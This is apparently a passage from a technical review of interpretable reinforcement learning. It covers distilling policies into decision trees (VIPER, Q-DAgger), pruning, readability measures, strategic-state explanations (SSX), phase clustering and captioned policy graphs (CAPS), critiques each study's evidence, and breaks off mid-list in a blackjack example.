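V(s) is the return the teacher expects from state s, and Q is its critic. On the floor of the mountain car's valley, the critic might give −100 for the best push and −102 for the worst, so the weight is the difference, 2. When the car is on the right-hand slope and only just fast enough to reach the flag, one push in the wrong direction could force it to go back for another run-up. The critic might then give −20 and −90, which makes the weight 70.

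VIPER applies this idea to decision trees. Like DAgger, it collects states and labels in rounds. But before fitting each tree, it draws a new training set from all the data, picking each state with probability proportional to its weight.

In the mountain car example, VIPER picks the state on the slope 35 times as often as the one on the valley floor. If both end up in the same leaf but need different actions, the leaf gets the action for the slope. The resampling also lets VIPER use standard tree-fitting software unchanged.

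Because VIPER's weight is a difference, a state doesn't count as critical just because little reward is left to collect. The ranking that Deproost and colleagues used in 2026 to place new regions did count states as critical for that reason. A weakness of VIPER's weight is that it depends on the worst action, even if the tree would never choose it. If one of three actions is disastrous and the other two are equally good, the state gets a high weight, and the tree may use questions to tell the two good actions apart.

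When a teacher has no critic, Bastani and colleagues replace Q with the logarithm of the teacher's probability for each action. If the teacher takes its most likely action 98% of the time and its least likely action 1% of the time, the weight is ln 98, or about 4.6. This weight measures the teacher's confidence, which may have little to do with how much a mistake would reduce the reward.

Q-DAgger removes the factor u, the largest loss one wrong action can cause, from DAgger's theoretical guarantee. The extra loss is at most Tε plus a constant, but ε now weights each error by the loss it causes. The bound is therefore better only if the copy is accurate in critical states. It also doesn't strictly apply to VIPER, because ordinary tree fitting doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

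The practical benefit was large in the Atari game Pong. Bastani and colleagues copied a Pong-playing network into a decision tree that received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle instead of pixels. The table shows the smallest tree that reached each return, where 21 is a perfect game. Node counts include both questions and leaves.

| Return in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
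|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The VIPER tree that scored 21 points was six times as large as the one that scored 20, so anyone who wants to read the policy might well accept the lower score. Robots need much bigger trees. A tree for the HalfCheetah kept 96% of its teacher's return but had 9,757 nodes.

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are larger than necessary for their performance. The best small policy may also behave differently from the best large one, a problem that Akrour and colleagues raised in 2020 and that *SPOT* (2025) calls the "imitation gap". Copying has the advantage of consistency. When Kohler and colleagues repeated their 2026 cart-pole experiment with different random seeds, the copied trees were nearly identical. A typical tree tested only whether the pole's angular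 velocity was above about 0.01, and pushed the cart right if it was and left if it wasn't. The best VIPER tree also tested the pole's angle.

### Turning every policy into the same kind of program

The 2025 study covered classic control tasks, MuJoCo robots and Atari games in which the state lists the objects on the screen. Its policies were linear (like the mountain car formulas), ordinary trees, oblique trees or small networks. A question in an oblique tree can combine variables, for example by comparing the positions of a ball and a paddle. Counting different sizes of tree and network separately, the study had 15 classes of policy.

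The number of leaves in a decision tree can't be compared with the number of weights in a neural network, so Kohler and colleagues measured how long each policy takes to choose an action and how many bytes it occupies. These measures correspond to Lipton's two senses of simulatability. Running time is a proxy for the work of following one decision, and size for the work of reading the whole policy.

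Before timing each policy, Kohler and colleagues "unfold" it into a plain program that carries out every multiplication, addition and comparison in sequence. Timing the original policies would be unfair, because standard software can do all the multiplications in a network layer with a single fast operation, while a person has to do them one at a time.

On the mountain car task, the unfolded linear policy needs six multiplications and six additions per decision, while a network with two hidden layers of 16 units each needs 336 multiplications.

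### Reading the mountain car program

The linear mountain car program that Kohler and colleagues print pushes roughly in the direction the car is already moving. Comparing its three scores in pairs gives the exact rule. Left beats right when

0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575 > −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

which simplifies to v < 0.044x + 0.013. The same calculation for coasting and pushing right gives the rest of the rule:

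- push left if v < 0.044x + 0.013
- otherwise, coast if v > 0.048 − 0.039x
- otherwise, push right

Apart from rounding, this rule gives the same actions as the program everywhere left of x = 0.41. It also shows where the program doesn't push in the direction the car is moving. At x = −1.0, the program starts pushing right while the car is still rolling up the left slope at speeds of up to 0.031. From rest at x = −0.5, it pushes right first.

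A reader can also find a mistake in the rule. At x = 0.2, with the car moving right at 0.02, the program pushes left and the car turns back. Pushing right the whole way would have brought it to the flag in 21 steps, according to the task's equations. The car may rarely be in this state, because a good run-up brings it to x = 0.2 at a higher speed, but an engineer might want to fix the mistake anyway.

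At x = 0.4 and v = 0.03, the program also pushes left, although the flag is just ahead. The wrong push doesn't matter here, because the car reaches the flag in four steps whichever way it pushes. Q-DAgger would give this state a weight of zero, while plain DAgger would count the push as a full error.

The simplified rule has four numbers and two multiplications, compared with nine numbers and six multiplications in the original. It should therefore do better on both of Kohler and colleagues' measures, even though the car behaves the same. The measures score a program, and the same policy can be written as a longer or shorter program. Differences in score between classes may depend partly on how much anyone has simplified the programs.

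### What the scores were checked against

To validate their measures, Kohler and colleagues compared the results with the conclusions of earlier user studies and found them similar. But those studies tested classifiers, which sort examples into categories, and nobody read the new policies. Following a classifier's decision is much like working out one of a controller's actions, so the earlier studies couldn't test whether people understand a controller's behaviour over many steps.

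The comparison also concerns broad differences, such as whether people find trees easier than networks. A measure that is accurate about these differences can still be unreliable for choosing between two trees, or between a tree and a short formula. A closer check would compare running times with how long participants took to work out actions from trees and networks in the studies by Silva and Paleja.

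Running time probably underestimates the advantage of trees over formulas. A processor multiplies a velocity by 30.830 about as quickly as it checks whether the velocity is above zero, but most people take far longer to do the multiplication and are more likely to get it wrong. A tree that needs ten comparisons could therefore score about the same as the linear mountain car policy but be much quicker to follow by hand. A simple improvement would be to count multiplications and comparisons separately and weight each by how long it takes a person.

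### Performance and formal verification

Kohler and colleagues found that making policies more readable doesn't necessarily lower their return, and sometimes raises it. No class of policy had the best balance of readability and return on every task, which makes sense because different classes suit different kinds of behaviour. In a version of cart pole where the cart also had to move right, Bastani and colleagues got a perfect score with a decision tree containing only one question. In mountain car, the border between pushing left and pushing right is slanted, which suits a linear policy better than an ordinary tree.

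The 2025 study also looked at formal verification, which means proving that a policy has a certain property in every state of some set. Networks that scored as more readable took less time to verify. Kohler and colleagues timed only networks, so their results don't show how long trees take to verify.

Bastani and colleagues had made that comparison in 2018. They calculated how far the numbers in a Pong state could change before the policy chose a different action. This took just under 2.9 seconds per state for the 769-node tree. A then-leading verification tool, applied to a network, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. The 7,967-node tree took 36 to 40 seconds, so smaller trees were also quicker to verify.

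Bastani and colleagues also verified a tree for a simplified Pong, in which the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent. The tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in tests, but a program that searches for ways to lose found one. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network didn't make this mistake, so the copying had introduced it. They found the part of the tree responsible and added one question at the top to select a safer action there. The program then proved, in under five seconds, that the corrected tree never loses.

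A person found and repaired a fault that tests had missed, and a computer confirmed the repair. This is perhaps the best argument for small trees, because it doesn't depend on how readable they seem to anyone. But the computer's check required exact rules for how the ball moves. For cart pole, the safety proof covered only the first ten steps and used simplified physics.

### Pruning a tree that is too large to read

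In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copy neural networks into large decision trees, then prune them. They make the copies with a 2024 method by Kohler and colleagues and allow up to 1,024 leaves. The trees tend to use all the leaves they are allowed, because the fitting algorithm doesn't penalise unnecessary questions. But on the mountain car task they stopped growing at 340 leaves, which is still a lot for a task that a formula with nine numbers can handle.

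Ringer and Tokic tried three ways of pruning. One limits the depth of the tree, and another stops asking questions once most of the recorded states in a node have the same action. The third, which did best on most tasks, removes the parts that the policy rarely uses:

1. The tree controls the task while the algorithm counts how often it passes through each node.
2. The algorithm removes a batch of the least-visited nodes, initially 32 for a tree with 1,024 leaves.
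3. It runs the smaller tree and measures its return.
4. If the return is too low, it puts the nodes back, splits the batch in half and tries each half separately, down to single nodes if necessary.
5. It removes any question whose two answers lead to the same action, which changes nothing about the policy.
6. It repeats these steps until it can't remove anything else, then tries the nodes that failed earlier once more.

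The test in step 4 is necessary because a rarely used node can be essential. For example, a lander might need a particular node only when it is about to tip over. The pruning algorithm checks whether a node is essential by removing it and running the policy, whereas Q-DAgger uses the critic to deal with the same problem.

The lowest acceptable return depends on the original tree's return R₀, the return R of the last accepted tree and two settings, δ and φ:

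- step limit: R − δ|R₀|
- floor: R₀ − (1 − φ)|R₀|
- ceiling: R₀ − δ|R₀|
- minimum return: the higher of the step limit and the floor, but never more than the ceiling

Suppose R₀ is 236.5, δ is 0.1 and φ is 0.6. The first smaller tree must score at least 212.9. If it scores 215, the next one may score as low as 191.4, but no tree may score below 141.9. If a tree scores 260, the step limit alone would require at least 236.4 from the next tree, but the ceiling lowers that minimum to 212.9.

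The pseudocode in the paper's appendix instead takes the lower of the step limit and the floor. With the same settings, the first tree's return could fall to 141.9 and the next tree's to 118.3, and nothing would stop the decline. The rule in the main text is presumably the intended one, since only it protects the return.

### How much of the return is noise

The most detailed results are for *LunarLanderContinuous*, the version of the lander task with adjustable thrust. The teacher's return was 262. The table shows some of the trees from one pruning sequence:

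| Leaves | Return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 |
| 121 | 136.8 ± 157.8 |
| 33 | 194.1 ± 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 |

With 33 leaves, the tree is about 3% of its original size and keeps 82% of its return. As the tree is pruned to this size, its return falls to 136.8 and then recovers. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning can improve a tree by removing branches that fit the teacher's recorded states too closely. That may explain the recovery, but the numbers are also very noisy.

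If the ± values are standard deviations across episodes, the number of test episodes determines which differences can be distinguished from chance. The recovery from 136.8 to 206.4 would exceed two standard errors with about 28 episodes per tree. The drop from 32 leaves to 31 would need about 90, and the small rise from 33 to 32 nearly 600. Ringer and Tokic don't report how many episodes they used. Readers can reasonably believe that the 1,024-leaf tree is better than the 121-leaf one, but the results don't justify choosing 32 leaves over 33.

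The noise also affects the pruning. The algorithm accepts a smaller tree if its measured return is high enough, so it can accept a bad tree after a lucky set of episodes. Trying failed nodes a second time makes this more likely. The measured returns of accepted trees are therefore probably a little too high on average. Testing the final tree on new episodes would correct for this.

A tree can also have an acceptable average return and still crash in some episodes. Suppose a tree lands well in four out of five episodes, with a return of 260, and crashes in the fifth, with a return of −100. Its average is 188 and its standard deviation is 144, which are close to the figures for several of the small trees in the sequence. Someone choosing a controller for a real spacecraft would want to know how often the tree crashes, and might reject it despite its average.

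On the walking robots, the trees lost most of their score in the first copy, before any pruning. The HalfCheetah copy scored 5,023 compared with its teacher's 8,898, and the Walker2D copy scored 1,815 compared with its teacher's 3,917. Ringer and Tokic think the limit of 1,024 leaves is probably to blame. The 9,757-node tree from 2018 fits this explanation, although its teacher was much weaker and may have been easier to copy. On simpler tasks, such as both mountain cars and the Swimmer, the copies were about as good as their teachers. On the version of the lander with a fixed list of actions, the tree outscored its teacher, 233 to 149.

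### Whether fewer leaves make a tree easier to read

Ringer and Tokic measure readability by the number of leaves, and acknowledge that this may not be enough. Freitas had discussed the drawbacks of judging models by size alone in *Comprehensible Classification Models* (2014). According to *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016), treating readability as a matter of complexity can produce oversimplified models that are neither accurate nor comprehensible. This literature on classifiers is also a reason to be cautious about time and bytes, which both measure complexity.

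The shape of a tree matters as well as its size. In a balanced tree with 32 leaves, every decision takes five questions. If the leaves hang off one long chain, a decision can take up to 31. Pruning by use might produce lopsided trees, with many questions about common situations and few about rare ones. That could suit someone who wants to understand normal operation, but an accident investigator would probably be more interested in the rare branches. Measuring the average and maximum number of questions per decision would take little extra work and would show these differences.

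A small tree can still be obscure if its questions use features from an image network. A trivial policy can also score well on size. In *ReShap*, two Atari agents took the same action throughout their recorded games, so their trees shrank to a single leaf. That is the best possible leaf count, but it shows only that the agent repeated one action. Another problem is that *ReShap* shows its larger trees cut to three levels but reports the fidelity and return of the full trees. Ringer and Tokic avoid this by measuring the return of each pruned tree.

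They also argue that recording every cut and its effect on the return makes the simplification itself transparent, which training a small tree directly would not do. The record could help an engineer find out why a certain branch is missing. But few people would read through hundreds of cuts to understand a policy, so most would rely on the final tree.

### A measure of mental effort

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Model Alignment*, copy Atari agents into behaviour trees, which organise actions into plans. One kind of node carries out steps in order, and another switches to a backup plan if the first fails. Their pruning algorithm, like Ringer and Tokic's, uses the size of the tree, in this case its depth and number of nodes. They also propose a "mental effort" score, which sounds closer to what readers experience, but it comes from NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire,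 so it still requires participants.

Ten people read explanations of several kinds of policy, answered multiple-choice questions and then filled in the questionnaire. They got 85% of the answers right and reported an effort of 40 with the behaviour trees, compared with 70% and 50 with ordinary decision trees. Wan and colleagues divide the percentage of correct answers by the reported effort to get a "cost-effectiveness ratio", which is 2.13 for behaviour trees and 1.40 for decision trees.

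The ratio can mislead, because an explanation that is easy to read but not very informative can score high. If people got 45% of answers right with an effort of 20, the ratio would be 2.25, higher than that of the behaviour trees. It is better to compare accuracy and effort separately, and both favour behaviour trees here. Still, the averages come from only ten people, and Wan and colleagues don't report how much individuals differed.

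The participants also got 65% of the answers right for a policy based on a neural network, only five percentage points less than for decision trees. Before answering, they read a short overview of each model and the context of each decision, which may have been enough to answer many of the questions. If so, the scores are weak evidence of how much people learned from the trees themselves. Asking the same questions of a group that saw only the overview would show how much the explanations added.

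## Grouping states by where the policy leads

A decision tree gives the action in each part of the state space, but to see where the agent is heading, a reader has to trace its actions one by one. States at the same stage of a task often need different actions. For example, in a room with one door, an agent might walk right from the left-hand wall and left from the right-hand wall, heading for the door in both cases.

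*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022; AAAI 2023) groups states by where the policy leads from them. Its method, Strategic State eXplanation (SSX), divides states into clusters called meta-states and picks a few strategic states in each to serve as intermediate goals.

SSX explains the network without replacing it, so it doesn't reduce performance. But nobody can run the explanation as a policy to measure its return or fidelity, so a misleading explanation is harder to detect than a bad decision tree.

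### Closeness as the probability of a path

The method assigns a step from state s to state s′ the length −log f(s, s′), where f(s, s′) is the probability that the agent takes that step when it follows its policy. Adding these lengths corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path between two states is also the most probable one.

Suppose the agent moves from A to B with probability 0.9, from B to C with probability 0.8, and from A straight to C with probability 0.1. The path through B has a probability of 0.72 and a length of 0.33, while the direct path has a length of 2.30. The closeness γ(A, C) is therefore 0.72. (The paper doesn't make clear whether γ is the probability or the length, but only the probability makes sense in the formula for strategic states.)

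Two squares on opposite sides of a wall are neighbours on the map, but they aren't close by this measure if the agent rarely walks around the wall. The measure also depends on direction, since an agent that always walks from the wall to the door may never walk back.

SSX also counts how many paths out of a meta-state Φ pass through a given state:

C(s, Φ) = the number of most probable paths that start at another state in Φ, end outside Φ and pass through s

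For example, a room might have three squares and a doorway, with two squares outside. Every path out passes through the doorway, so the doorway's count is 3 × 2 = 6. A square that lies on the way out from only one other square has a count of 1 × 2 = 2.

### Forming the meta-states

SSX first gives every state new coordinates by spectral clustering, a standard technique that places states near each other if likely paths connect them. (The coordinates are eigenvectors of the Laplacian, a matrix built from the closeness of all pairs of states.) It then looks for the division into meta-states that minimises this total:

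sum over meta-states Φ, and over states s in Φ, of [ ‖s − c_Φ‖² − η · C(s, Φ) ]

Here c_Φ is the average position of the states in Φ. The first term is the k-means objective. The second favours putting a state in a meta-state if the paths out of that meta-state pass through the state. This helps to place a doorway that is about equally far from the centres of two rooms. With η near zero, the meta-states tend to be similar in size, with few likely moves between them. A larger η tends to produce a few large meta-states. Luss and colleagues found the method stable for values of η up to 5.

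The algorithm runs as follows:

1. The user chooses the number of meta-states, and the algorithm computes the coordinates.
2. It assigns every state to a meta-state at random and computes the averages.
3. It moves each state to the meta-state for which ‖s − c_Φ‖² − η · C(s, Φ) is smallest.
4. It recomputes the averages and the total.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the total hardly changes.

Luss and colleagues state that this algorithm converges because the total has a lower limit and falls in every round. That would guarantee that the algorithm stops, but not that it finds the best division. As with k-means, a different random start can lead to a different result.

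Even the paper's argument that the algorithm must stop has a gap, because it doesn't rule out rounds in which the total cost rises. In k-means, the cost of moving one state doesn't depend on where the others go, so moving them all at once can only lower the total. In SSX, the cost C(s, Φ) depends on which other states belong to Φ. If two states are in different meta-states and each lies on the other's way out, each may move to the other's meta-state, leaving them apart again. A limit on the number of rounds would solve this in practice, provided the algorithm keeps the best division it has found.

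### Choosing the strategic states

A good strategic state lies on many paths out of its meta-state, but two neighbouring squares in front of the same door would tell the reader the same thing. SSX therefore scores a set of strategic states by adding their path counts and subtracting a penalty for each pair that is close together:

score = sum of C(g, Φ) − λ · sum over pairs of max(γ(g, h), γ(h, g))

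Suppose a room has a door A with 40 paths out, a square beside it with 38, and a second door B with 30. The closeness to A is 0.9 for the square and 0.1 for B, and λ is 50, the value Luss and colleagues used for their grid of rooms. The method picks door A first. Adding the square next would change the score by 38 − 50 × 0.9 = −7, while adding B would change it by 30 − 50 × 0.1 = 25, so the method picks B second.

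Choosing the best single addition each time is called greedy selection. It suits submodular scores, where the gain from adding a state never grows as the set gets larger. With such a score, a state that adds little now can't become valuable later in combination with others, so it is safe to skip. The SSX score is submodular because a new state's gain is its path count minus one penalty for each state already in the set.

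A classic theorem guarantees that greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the best possible score for a set of a given size, if gains diminish and adding a state never lowers the score. Luss and colleagues prove that the gains diminish, but the −7 shows that adding a state can lower the score. They don't prove how close greedy selection comes to the best set. For two strategic states in a room of 25 squares, a computer could check all 300 pairs. But there are more than eight trillion ways to choose five states out of 1,000, and greedy selection needs only about 5,000 evaluations.

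Luss and colleagues keep adding strategic states as long as each one raises the score by at least 10%. The meta-state that contains the agent's final goal has that goal as its only strategic state.

### Four rooms and their doors

The clearest example is an 11-by-11 grid of squares, divided by walls into four rooms. The state is the agent's position, and the goal is in the upper right corner. When Luss and colleagues asked for four meta-states, each one matched a room almost exactly, even though SSX used only information about how the policy moves between squares.

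In the three rooms without the goal, the strategic states are the doors. In the two that border the goal's room, SSX first picks the door that leads directly into it. The reader learns that the agent leaves each room through a door and prefers the one next to the goal.

Luss and colleagues compared SSX with VIPER, the tree-copying method, which groups squares by action. The squares where the agent moves up or left are scattered over the grid and hard to describe in words. But VIPER gives the exact action on every square, while SSX gives only a destination. Luss and colleagues suggest adding directions, such as "two steps up and three steps right to reach the door".

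*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) also groups states by action, but only around one state at a time. It finds the connected neighbourhood of states in which the agent takes the same action, and the smallest changes to the state that would change that action. Unlike SSX, which explains where the agent is going, this explains why it turns left on a particular square.

The four rooms are a weak test of whether SSX explains the policy, because any agent that reaches the goal has to use the doors. Older methods find such bottlenecks from random walks, without looking at a trained policy. Only the preference for certain doors reveals something about this agent, and we would expect that preference from an agent taking a sensible route. A more convincing test would use an agent with a strange habit, such as a long detour through the wrong room, and check whether its strategic states reveal that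 habit.

### Looking a few moves ahead

The other three tasks have too many states to list, so SSX starts from one situation and includes only the states the agent can reach within a few moves. To get an idea of the whole policy, a reader has to look at explanations from several starting points.

In *Door-Key*, an agent sees a 7-by-7 patch of the grid in front of it and must go through a door to reach a goal. Luss and colleagues trained one agent with a locked door and one with an unlocked door, and looked at most six moves ahead. The strategic states for the locked door show the agent looking for the key, getting it and opening the door with it. Those for the unlocked door show the agent looking for the door, having passed through it and moving towards the goal. In one of the unlocked-door states, the agent faces the door but doesn't move closer, which Luss and colleagues find harder to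 explain.

They also trained two agents on a small version of Pac-Man with one ghost and one pill that lets Pac-Man eat the ghost. The EAT agent earns rewards for eating food, and the HUNT agent for eating the ghost. In one example, the EAT agent's strategic states show it eating food, then avoiding the ghost and ignoring the pill. The HUNT agent's strategic states show it chasing the ghost after taking the pill, or staying away from the pill while the ghost is near it.

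The last task is Pong. In one situation, the paddle in the strategic state is near the bottom of the screen, and in another it is above the ball. Luss and colleagues interpret the first as waiting to see where the opponent goes and the second as preparing an angled shot. These interpretations are plausible, but the boards show only where the paddle is.

In the Pac-Man game, Pac-Man and the ghost together have up to seven possible moves at each step, which could produce nearly six million states after eight steps. Many of these are duplicates because both often go back and forth, so in practice the number of states grows as if there were two or three moves per step, giving between 256 and 6,561 states after eight. That is manageable, although SSX requires the closeness of every pair of states, which means about 43 million values for 6,561 states. Counting only a sample of the outgoing paths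 cut the time for that step by about half and moved Pac-Man's position in the main strategic state by less than one square on average.

The method also needs reliable transition probabilities. In Pong, Luss and colleagues had no access to the opponent's policy, so they estimated the probabilities from simulated play. A move that happens once in a hundred times has a 61% chance of not appearing in 50 attempts, in which case the paths that depend on it are missing. The method also has difficulty when neither the policy nor the game is random, because each state then leads to only one other and most pairs of states have no path between them.

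To test stability, Luss and colleagues varied how far ahead SSX looked in Pac-Man. Pac-Man's position in the main strategic state changed by an average of 0.70 to 1.29 squares. They note that larger differences in range generally produce larger changes, but his position changed most between ranges of five and six steps. Removing three pieces of food from the starting board moved Pac-Man by 0.63 squares. Because Pac-Man can't get far in three to six steps, these small distances are weak evidence of stability. Comparing them with the distance between randomly chosen states would show how stable the method is.

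### Guessing what Pac-Man wants

Luss and colleagues tested SSX with an online questionnaire for people with quantitative or technical backgrounds, who weren't necessarily AI experts. They removed five of the 37 responses as probable duplicates, which left 32. Each participant saw ten SSX explanations and ten based on VIPER. Half of each set came from the EAT agent and half from the HUNT agent. For each explanation, participants answered "Hunt", "Eat" or "Unclear".

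The SSX explanations showed rows of game boards, each row ending with the strategic state on a pink background. The VIPER explanations showed five rules from a decision tree, with three boards that highlighted where Pac-Man, the ghost and the pill could be under each rule. Participants first saw a worked example of each type.

Participants identified the agent's objective more accurately with SSX (paired t-test, p = 0.01), though the paper shows the accuracies only in a bar chart. They found fewer than 5% of SSX explanations unclear, compared with more than 25% of VIPER explanations. They also rated SSX higher on five-point scales for completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and ease of understanding (p < 0.00002 for each).

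With 32 participants, a p-value of 0.01 corresponds to an accuracy gain of about half a standard deviation. If the ratings come from the same kind of test, their effects are at least 0.9 standard deviations, so people's preference for SSX was clearer than its effect on their answers. Some of the accuracy gain may reflect a greater willingness to answer. Someone who guesses between "Hunt" and "Eat" is right half the time, so if participants had guessed where they would otherwise have answered "Unclear", the 20-point difference in unclear answers would alone raise accuracy by about ten points. Reporting accuracy among the definite answers would separate better understanding from greater willingness to answer.

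The study still shows more than a preference for the display, because participants answered more questions correctly with SSX. It tested whether people could recognise which of two goals an agent had. Participants didn't have to predict a move, a route or a mistake, although Luss and colleagues describe the study as a test of how well explanations help people predict a policy's behaviour. The comparison also favours SSX, since VIPER's rules describe actions and the questions were about goals.

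The study also does not show that choosing strategic states matters. A few random boards from a game, or a short recording, might show just as well whether Pac-Man is collecting food or chasing a ghost. Luss and colleagues left out methods that show important stretches of play because those require estimates of the critic's values, although they made such estimates for the same game in an appendix. There they ranked states by the difference in value between the best and worst actions, much as VIPER weights states. This ranking picked out boards where the choice of action matters, such as those with Pac-Man next to the pill, which are not necessarily boards the agent tries to reach.

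Two later studies used more demanding tasks. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested two kinds of summary on 20 people, who answered questions about how several agents coordinate. *From Actions to Words* (2025) used a goal-directed, a short-sighted and a random agent, and its questions showed a video of the correct agent next to videos of two unrelated ones. Both agents in the Pac-Man study were trained to play well. Including a short-sighted agent is useful because an explanation should also help people recognise a bad policy.

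### Finding the phases of a run

Luss and colleagues left continuous states for future work. In a continuous state space, an agent almost never visits the same state twice, so there are no repeated transitions to count. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, therefore cluster similar states, then count transitions between clusters. Neither this paper nor its follow-up cites Luss and colleagues or includes a user study.

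They recorded 5,000 steps of a trained HalfCheetah and used a technique called UMAP to place the states on a flat map where similar ones are close together. They then divided the map into between 2 and 20 clusters and kept the number that made the next cluster easiest to predict. The measure of unpredictability for cluster i is its entropy:

H_i = −(sum over clusters j of p_ij · log p_ij)

where p_ij is the probability that the next state is in cluster j. The policy's movements therefore influence only the number of clusters, while similarity decides which states go together.

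The best number of clusters was ten. From cluster 3, the robot went to cluster 4 in 609 of 620 recorded transitions, which gives an entropy of 0.10. From cluster 5, where the robot takes off, it went to cluster 0 in 276 cases and to cluster 6 in 244, which gives an entropy of 0.87. The robot repeats a short six-phase cycle if it goes to cluster 0, but if it goes to cluster 6, it leans further back in the air, lands on the rear leg or both legs, and needs four extra phases before it returns to cluster 0.

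To explain this fork, Yasui and colleagues fitted a simple additive model to the robot's actions before each outcome. The body's rotation speed had more influence on the joints before the longer cycle, and they conclude that the policy switches according to this momentum. But they sorted the states by what happened next, so the models show that the two groups differ, but not why. Changing only the rotation speed in the simulator and watching which cycle follows would test the explanation directly.

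Two months later, *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matuki and Sato, 2026) reported that the same method did not find consistent phases for the Ant or the Walker2D. One reason is that a cluster is easy to predict if the robot rarely leaves it. If the robot stays in a cluster 99% of the time, the entropy is only 0.08, even when it leaves for one of nine other clusters at random.

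They now cluster each state together with the action, the next state and the next action, so that similar poses with different continuations can end up in different phases. They also choose the number of clusters with a new score:

score = sum over clusters i of w_i · (1 − P_ii) · (highest P_ij for any other cluster j)

Here w_i is the share of steps in cluster i, and P_ii is the probability of staying there. The score rose from 0.17 to 0.46 on the Ant and from 0.78 to 0.85 on the HalfCheetah, but only from 0.007 to 0.023 on the Walker2D.

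The Walker2D's low score may reflect long phases rather than an irregular order, because the formula penalises long phases twice. If a phase lasts five steps on average and the same phase always follows it, both factors are 0.2 and the score is 0.04, although the order is perfectly regular. In the same regular order, a phase that lasts one step would score 1. Dividing the highest P_ij by 1 − P_ii would measure how regular the order is, regardless of phase length.

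## A policy summarised as a graph with captions in plain language

A graph of numbered clusters shows the order in which an agent moves through them, but not what each cluster means. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) presents CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries), a method that gives each cluster a caption in English. CAPS draws a policy as a directed graph in which each node is an abstract state, a cluster of states that the reader can treat as one. The arrows leaving a node show which actions the agent takes there and how likely each next node is. As with SSX, the network still chooses the actions, and the graph only explains them.

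*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) had already summarised policies as Markov chains of abstract states. In a Markov chain, the probability of each next node depends only on the current node, and CAPS makes the same assumption.

### From 500 recorded steps to a graph

CAPS builds the graph as follows:

1. The agent runs for up to 500 steps. For each step, the algorithm records the state, the action, the next state, the state's value (the return the agent expects from there) and the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, which is low when the agent strongly prefers one action.
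2. An algorithm named CLTree clusters these records. It scatters artificial points evenly over the space and trains a decision tree to separate the real records from the artificial ones. The leaves where real records are concentrated become the clusters.
3. Cutting the tree nearer the top produces fewer, larger clusters. The algorithm scores the clusters at each height and keeps the set with the lowest score.
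4. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting the recorded moves between clusters.
5. It marks the tenth of the nodes with the lowest average entropy as critical.
6. It writes a caption for each node.

The score in step 3 is:

score = average value error + average action entropy + α · number of nodes

The value error is the squared difference between the average value of a node's states and the discounted average value of the nodes that follow. The action entropy is high when the agent takes different actions within a node. Suppose α, the penalty for each node, is 0.5. Four nodes with a value error of 6 and an entropy of 0.5 score 8.5. Eight nodes with a value error of 2 and an entropy of 0.3 score 6.3, and sixteen nodes with a value error of 1 and an entropy of 0.2 score 9.2. The algorithm chooses eight nodes because they have the lowest score.

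The value error, as printed, leaves out the reward for the step itself. Every step in the mountain car task gives a reward of −1, so even a perfect graph has an error of about 1 in each node, and a slightly wrong graph can score better. The value error can also far outweigh the entropy. A mismatch of three steps adds 9 to a node's error, while the entropy over three actions can't exceed about 1.1 (with natural logarithms). Nodes that mix actions may therefore still score well, as long as their values fit.

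Low entropy in step 5 means that the agent is confident, not that a mistake would be serious. Liu and colleagues measure how serious a mistake would be only for policies that don't output probabilities. For those policies, they use a gap in value like the one VIPER uses, and a large gap marks a critical state.

### Captions from hand-written predicates

The captions depend on predicates that the user has to write, which are simple statements that are true or false in a given state. For the mountain car, five describe the position, such as "At the bottom", and five describe the velocity, such as "Moving left slowly". The user also has to decide where "slowly" ends and "quickly" begins, and to group the predicates that can't be true at the same time. McCalmon, Le and colleagues published their code as *CAPS*, and anyone using it on a new task also has to write a function that runs the agent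 and records its steps.

CAPS includes a predicate in a node's caption if the predicate holds in more than a chosen share of the node's states. A 2017 method by Hayes and Shah required the predicate to hold in all of them, and for one cart-pole node that rule produced no caption. The CAPS caption for the same node begins "Pole is standing up and cart is either moving left or right". The part about the cart adds little, since a cart is almost always moving left or right.

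CAPS joins predicates from the same group with "or". It joins predicates from different groups with "and" if they are strongly correlated across the node's states, and with "or" if they aren't. Correlation is a poor measure for this purpose. Suppose that in a node of 100 states, "On the left slope" holds in 90, "Moving left slowly" holds in 90, and both hold in 81. Their correlation is zero, so CAPS uses "or", although "and" would be right for 81 states. If a predicate holds in every state, the correlation is undefined. Counting the states where both predicates hold would avoid these problems.

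Because CAPS writes the captions after clustering, badly chosen predicates can spoil the labels but not the graph underneath.

### Reading a hill climb and a card game

The mountain car graph starts at "At the bottom and Moving right slowly". There the agent sometimes pushes left, sometimes right and sometimes coasts, which builds up speed. It eventually reaches "High up on the left slope and Moving left slowly", where it coasts with 100% probability. The node also shows an expected 47 steps to the goal and a 0% chance of failure. The path then leads to a node where the car is climbing the right slope quickly, and finally to the flag.

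Liu and colleagues conclude that the agent stops accelerating once it is high enough on the left, and that momentum carries it to the goal. Under the task's equations, however, even a car that starts from rest at the far left edge and coasts gets only to about x = 0.15, while the flag is at 0.5. The engine must push right somewhere on the way, and even the designers' reading of the graph leaves out this step.

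The graph for blackjack is easier to check. The agent sees its own total, the dealer's visible card and whether it holds an ace that can count as 11. It can draw a card or stop. The graph contains:

- a node for totals up to 16, where the agent draws 100% of the time
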